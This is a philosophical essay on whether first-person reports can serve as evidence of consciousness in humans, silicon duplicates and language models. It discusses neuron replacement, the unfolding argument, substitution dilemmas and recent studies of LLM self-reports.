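A biological theorist who gives the realizationist reply can treat Ana's statement that her foot hurts as good evidence that she is in pain, but has to treat the same words from her silicon duplicate as no evidence at all.

A report supports the claim that a speaker is conscious only if the speaker is more likely to make it when conscious than when not. This holds among people, since someone who is awake and in pain often says so and someone under a general anaesthetic does not. But the theory implies that systems without M are never conscious, so nothing they say can raise the probability that they are.

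Suppose someone picks a speaker at random from ninety people with sore feet and ten duplicates, and hides the speaker behind a curtain. The speaker says "my foot hurts". All hundred would have said this, so the biological theorist should still put the chance that the speaker is in pain at 90 per cent. When the curtain opens, she will move to nearly 100 per cent if she sees a person, or to zero if she sees a duplicate. But she relies on her theory to make this change, and a functionalist looking at the same speaker would be confident of the pain in either case.

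She also can't use such reports to support the theory itself. Ana's duplicate could propose the opposite theory, that only silicon feels pain, and cite its own sincere complaints. Reports do help researchers choose between mechanisms that can occur separately in people. For example, researchers can show a person a faint picture many times and compare activity at the front and back of the cortex on trials where the person reports seeing it and trials where they don't. But in every person so far, living tissue has carried the structure behind the reports, so no such comparison has tested the tissue and the structure separately.

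### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In his 1995 paper, Chalmers tries to break the tie by asking what would happen as surgeons gradually replaced his brain with silicon. They first replace one neuron with a chip that does the same local job. Tiny converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's output back again. When the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. They continue until no neurons are left. At every stage, he would say exactly what he would have said without the surgery.

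Chalmers calls the person halfway through the replacement Joe. He imagines Joe at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, and considers what the game might be like for him.

Perhaps Joe's experience is still complete and will vanish all at once when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. They could then turn his experience on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump and any particular threshold would be arbitrary.

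Searle suggested that the patient might realize he was going blind and want to cry out, but hear his own voice say that he saw a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could be having these new thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done anyway, and Searle would hardly say that the chips were having the thoughts. A realizationist has another reason to reject Searle's suggestion, because it implies that Joe's true beliefs about his experience play no part in what he says.

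The remaining possibility is that Joe's experience has faded. He exclaims at the vivid uniforms but sees only a tepid pink, and he complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. Chalmers finds this hard to believe too, because Joe would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he feels. Unlike the blind people who believe that they can see, whose ability to form beliefs is damaged, Joe forms beliefs as well as anyone. Chalmers concludes that the experience most likely never fades, and that the final silicon system is conscious.

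A realizationist who maintains that the duplicate is unconscious will probably have to say that Joe is wrong about his experience. How wrong he is depends on where M still contributes to his words, not simply on how much. If the surgeons start with the areas that control speech, chips soon produce his speech, but living neurons still process the colours and trigger the remark about bright red, which may be perfectly true. If they start with the visual areas, living neurons further forward still form the judgment and move his mouth, although his experience of red may already have gone. M helps to cause the remark in both cases, but the remark is true only if M operates in the process that constitutes the experience.

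A defender can explain Joe's mistake without faulting his reasoning. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) argues that if the front of the brain receives the same input from the back, introspection could well miss a real change in experience. Similarly, if someone replaces a car's fuel tank with a box that sends the signal for "full", the gauge will be wrong even though it isn't broken. Chalmers's claim that rational people are not so badly mistaken is based on people who still have all their neurons, so it is weak evidence about Joe.

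On this defence, Ana's sincerity, attentiveness and good sense do not guarantee that she is right about her experience, since Joe has the same qualities and is wrong about his. Her reports are better evidence than his only because nothing has replaced the tissue that matters, and she cannot check this by introspection. Chalmers raises a related worry. The molecules in our neurons change constantly, so if experience depended on such details, it might be changing all the time without our noticing. A biological theorist can answer this worry more easily, because those changes leave electrochemical signalling in place.

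In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen explores a reply that assumes consciousness has vague boundaries and conscious brain activity has a holistic structure. If both are true, Joe might go from clearly conscious to borderline conscious without a long stage of definite but faded experience that he misdescribes.

Replacing neurons one by one need not change Φ, so integrated information theorists would face the same difficulty only if the surgeons changed how the parts are connected.

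### Unfolding a network

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue against what they call causal structure theories, including integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory. They do so by comparing recurrent networks, which have feedback connections, with feed-forward ones.

The simplest way to unfold a recurrent network is to build a separate set of its units for each moment. In the earlier example, units A and B copy each other at every step. To reproduce three steps, we need four pairs in a row. The second A copies the first B, the second B copies the first A, and so on down the row. The last pair ends up in the state the original pair would have reached, but no signal returns to a unit it has left.

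The same method works for larger networks. If *x*ₜ is the state of all the units at step *t* and *u*ₜ is the input, the network follows some rule

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ).

The unfolded version applies *F* once in each layer and passes the result to the next. Each input enters and each output leaves at the layer for its moment. A network of *n* units running for *T* steps needs about *n* × *T* units when unfolded. If we treated a brain's 86 billion neurons as simple units that update every millisecond, unfolding ten seconds of activity would require about 860 trillion units, and after those ten seconds the system would have no layers left.

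Doerig and colleagues rely on more general mathematical proofs that recurrent and feed-forward networks can each approximate any input–output function as closely as one likes. As a practical example, researchers built a feed-forward network in 2013 that played Atari video games at a superhuman level, and others matched it with a recurrent network in 2015.

One can also add integrated information (Φ) to a network without changing its output. Doerig and colleagues do this by inserting a recurrent device with high Φ, which transforms the signals passing through it, followed by a feed-forward network that reverses the transformation. They argue that, with a suitable device, one could build a system that reports seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it is smelling ham.

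Their main argument has four premises.

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field depend on subjective reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feed-forward systems with the same inputs and outputs, and the other way round.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart without measuring their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

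If defenders of a causal structure theory accept that the feed-forward system is conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment could show that they are wrong, so Doerig and colleagues consider the theory outside science. They say that already accepting the theory is the only reason to believe that the recurrent system alone is conscious.

They also apply the argument to part of a brain. Suppose surgeons replaced the areas that process sound with a feed-forward implant that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would still say that the rain sounded like music. An integrated information theorist who thinks the patient's experience of sound has changed must treat the patient as a biological theorist treats Joe.

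A realizationist can accept the second premise, since it amounts to saying that recurrence is not necessary for the reports. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes the problem as the lack of a necessary correlation between the supposed basis of consciousness and a particular input–output behaviour. Recurrence could still cause the reports in people. Similarly, smoke and influenza both cause coughs, but doctors can establish that influenza is making a particular patient cough.

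But doctors can test for the virus and also examine the patient's lungs. Researchers can estimate how integrated a brain is, but they have no separate test for experience to check the reports against. Doerig and colleagues also point out that Φ could be a useful marker of human consciousness without being its basis, because integrated networks usually need fewer neurons and a brain has to fit inside a skull.

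### Starting from one's own case

Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, defend causal structure theories against what they see as a behaviourist restriction on the evidence. A blog post, *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), summarizes the defence, which starts from the link between experience and report that each of us knows first-hand. When researchers compare a person with a sealed box that gives the same answers, they may also consider what they know about the person's insides.

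Larissa Albantakis and other proponents of integrated information theory similarly want to test the theory first in people, whose reports we have most reason to trust, and then extend it to harder cases. Niccolò Negro argues that the theory is "phenomenology-first", meaning it starts from the structure of our own experience. On his view, critics who allow only third-person evidence assume what is in dispute.

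This approach suits a realizationist. Ana can start from her own pain, notice that it leads her to complain, and infer that similar creatures who complain are also in pain. She has less reason to extend the inference to a computer. But her own case does not show which similarities matter, because her living tissue and her functional organization have always occurred together. She shares both with other people, and only the organization with her silicon duplicate.

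Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that science needs measurements, and that researchers can measure first-person experience only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* (2021) identifies the most heated part of the debate as the closely related question of whether the field needs first-person data that go beyond anything in reports.

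Herzog and colleagues also argue that integrated information theory undermines itself. They say that consciousness, as the theory describes it, is completely dissociated from anything measurable and therefore has no causal power. If so, we cannot trust reports about experience, yet the theory's axioms, its supposedly certain claims about experience, depend on such reports.

A realizationist should reject the inference from dissociation to a lack of causal power, for the reason Block gave with his hydraulic computer. But an integrated information theorist still has to show that Φ itself affects what people say. Otherwise, the worry about the axioms remains.

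### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem affects far more than causal structure theories. They begin with a physical system *p* and a data set *o* that researchers obtain by measuring it. The data set has two relevant parts:

- *o*ᵢ, the internal data, such as a brain scan, from which a theory predicts the system's experience;
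- *o*ᵣ, the report data, such as words or button presses, from which an experimenter infers it.

Let pred(*o*) be the set of experiences that the theory allows, and inf(*o*) the experience that the experimenter infers. There is a falsification when

inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*).

Either the prediction or the inference must then be wrong.

Next, suppose we can swap *p* for another system, *S*(*p*), that gives the same report but for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction. Writing obs(*p*) for the data sets that *p* could produce, Kleiner and Hoel require that

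pred(obs(*p*)) ∩ pred(obs(*S*(*p*))) = ∅.

In a substitution, two systems give the same reports, but a theory's predictions for them have no experience in common. The experimenter infers the same experience for both systems because their reports match, so the inference must conflict with at least one of the predictions. For example, if Ana and a computer both report pain, and the theory predicts pain only in Ana, then inferring pain in both conflicts with the prediction for the computer.

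Kleiner and Hoel call the two kinds of data independent if the internal data can change while the report data stay the same. They prove that if the data are independent and the theory makes some incompatible predictions, there is a substitution for every possible report. They conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

One might avoid this by tying predictions to reports. In the extreme case, which they call strict dependence, the report data fix the internal data:

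*o*ᵢ = *f*(*o*ᵣ).

If a theory says that people experience exactly what they can report, no report could conflict with its predictions. So unless the theory is already false, no experiment could falsify it. Kleiner and Hoel think this arguably applies to some versions of global workspace theory.

Realizationism about mechanisms implies independence, because it allows the same reports with and without M. Its defender can avoid the first conclusion by denying that identical reports always justify the same inference. The proof shows that for every report, the inference or the theory is wrong about some system, but not that the inference is wrong about every system that makes the report. A realizationist can say that "I am in pain" supports an inference to pain in Ana but not in the computer.

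Kleiner and Hoel consider a similar proposal, to test theories only on humans. They object that this would make the behaviour of other animals worthless as evidence. If an octopus acted as though it were in pain and a theory predicted no pain, researchers would have to accept the theory's prediction. A biological theorist can avoid this objection by accepting reports and behaviour as evidence from anything with M, since an octopus also has electrochemical signalling.

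Their other objection is harder to avoid. Even in a single human brain, an intervention such as magnetic stimulation might change the internal data without changing the report. For integrated information theory, disabling Ana's silent neurons while she looks at a clear sky would be an example. The biological theorist has the opposite difficulty. Everyone whose reports she accepts has living tissue, so she cannot use those reports to test her claim that consciousness requires living tissue.

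Kleiner and Hoel compare this with measuring temperature. Physicists can measure the motion of a gas's molecules with one instrument and the gas's temperature with a thermometer, and then check whether a theory connects the two correctly. A realizationist can say that a report is a little like a thermometer reading, because the experience helps to produce it. But she also thinks that some systems produce the same report without the experience, and she has no independent way to identify them.

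The dilemma would favor functionalists less if it also applied to them. In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) argues that the dilemma doesn't apply to a broad class of functionalist theories, because no substitutions exist for them. On these theories, a system that keeps the relevant function also keeps the predicted experience.

### Rival explanations of the same report

White reaches a similar stalemate without the mathematics. When someone says "I can't see how consciousness could be physical", a dualist can say that a non-physical experience helped produce the words. A reductive realist, who identifies experiences with physical or functional states, can say that those states produced the words and that our concepts make the states seem non-physical. A strong illusionist can say that an introspective model produced the words and that no experience was involved.

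White thinks a realist needs to claim only that consciousness helps produce *some* problem reports. The realist can allow that purely physical processes could produce others, and perhaps sometimes do. A strong illusionist has to deny that any report comes from real experience, since even one that did would show that experience exists.

This helps the realizationist defend herself, because her explanation is not shown to be false just because a rival also explains the evidence. White adds that the realizationist need not rely only on reports, since she can also reflect on her own experience. But for the same reason, she cannot use reports to support her view over its rivals. White's argument concerns broad positions on the hard problem, but it applies at least as well to the choice between a mechanism and the structure it carries, because the two sides can agree on every physical detail of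 how Ana came to speak.

### Reports made by machines

White doubts that we could find out whether experience helps to produce the problem reports of future AIs or of aliens with very different bodies. Chalmers was more confident in 1987, when he argued that almost any intelligent machine would say that it was conscious and be puzzled by the fact. He concluded that a convincing theory of consciousness would have to attribute consciousness to machines. A realizationist can accept that machines would make these reports but deny that a theory must therefore count them as conscious.

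In 2017, Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a small program to model people's judgments about consciousness. They gave an automated theorem prover some assumptions about colours and an agent's experiences of them, and it derived conclusions that resembled people's intuitions. Its output showed that a simple process could reach such conclusions, but gave little reason to think the program felt anything.

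Language models, trained on enormous amounts of human writing, now produce much more fluent reports. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Cameron Berg and colleagues prompted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to keep attending to their own processing, then asked them about any experience they had. The models described experiences much more often than after control prompts. In a further test on a Llama model, the researchers altered internal features associated with deception and role-play. The model claimed to be conscious in 96 per cent of trials when the researchers suppressed these features, and in 16 per cent when they strengthened them.

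The result shows that the features affect whether the model makes the claim, but not that the claim is true. Suppressing them might make the model either more honest or more likely to repeat what people usually say about themselves.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, 2025) tested whether a model's reports depend on the states they describe. Lindsey recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is evidence that an internal state can cause a report about it, which is part of what is needed to meet the meta-problem challenge. But a state can cause an accurate report of itself without feeling like anything, and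 a biological theorist would say this was true of the injected state.

Training on human writing creates a further complication for realizationists. If M caused people to describe their pains, and a language model learned to talk about pain from those descriptions, then M is an indirect cause of what the model says. The model's words are therefore evidence that the people who wrote the training text have M. They would be evidence that the model has M only if they depended on M in the model itself.

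Using a version of the substitution argument, Hoel argues that no theory that is both testable and non-trivial could count current language models as conscious. Suppose we replace a program *N*, which computes a function *f* from inputs to outputs, with the shortest program that computes *f*. If a theory's verdict about consciousness changes, its predictions conflict with inferences from the unchanged outputs. If no such replacement could change the verdict, the details of *N* do not matter and the theory is trivial. Hoel thinks current language models are especially open to such replacements because their internal settings generally stay the same while people use them. He suggests that consciousness requires continual learning.

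Realizationists can resist this argument as well. Someone who thinks M is a particular kind of computation could say that a language model has it, that the shorter program lacks it, and that only the model's reports come from experience. The two would produce the same words, as Ana and her duplicate do. Realizationists can therefore use their reply equally well to defend a theory on which some machines are conscious or one on which none are.

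### An experiment to separate M from the structure

To separate M from the structure it carries, an experimenter would have to change one without changing the other. In the 1995 paper, Chalmers imagines such an experiment on himself. A surgeon installs a silicon copy of a small circuit in his brain, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control. Someone flips the switch while Chalmers looks at a red apple. If experience depends on the material, his experience might change from red to blue and back, but he would not notice.

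Chalmers thinks performing the experiment is pointless, because we already know that he would report a constant shade of red. He says the result would further convince him that functional organization determines experience, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. A realizationist can dispute it, since her theory predicts the same report. Taking part in the experiment oneself wouldn't help either, because after each flip the subject would have the same beliefs about what the apple had looked like a moment earlier.

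The same difficulty applies to any experiment that relies on reports, because a change in what the subject says would mean the structure had changed too.

Experiments could still show how much the structure includes. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a "chip test", in which surgeons replace part of someone's brain with chips and see whether the person reports a loss of experience. Suppose the chips copy everything physiologists know about the original neurons, but patients say colours look washed out. That would show that the tissue was doing something the chips did not, perhaps through nitric oxide or electric fields. Engineers could then try to copy that too. If every improved chip failed, biological theorists would have good evidence that only living tissue could produce our reports, and they would no longer need the realizationist reply.

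If an improved chip succeeded, patients would say that colours looked as bright as ever. The functionalist would believe them, but the biological theorist could still say that the patients were in Joe's position. To decide between the two views, researchers would need a sign of experience that did not depend on reports or on either theory.
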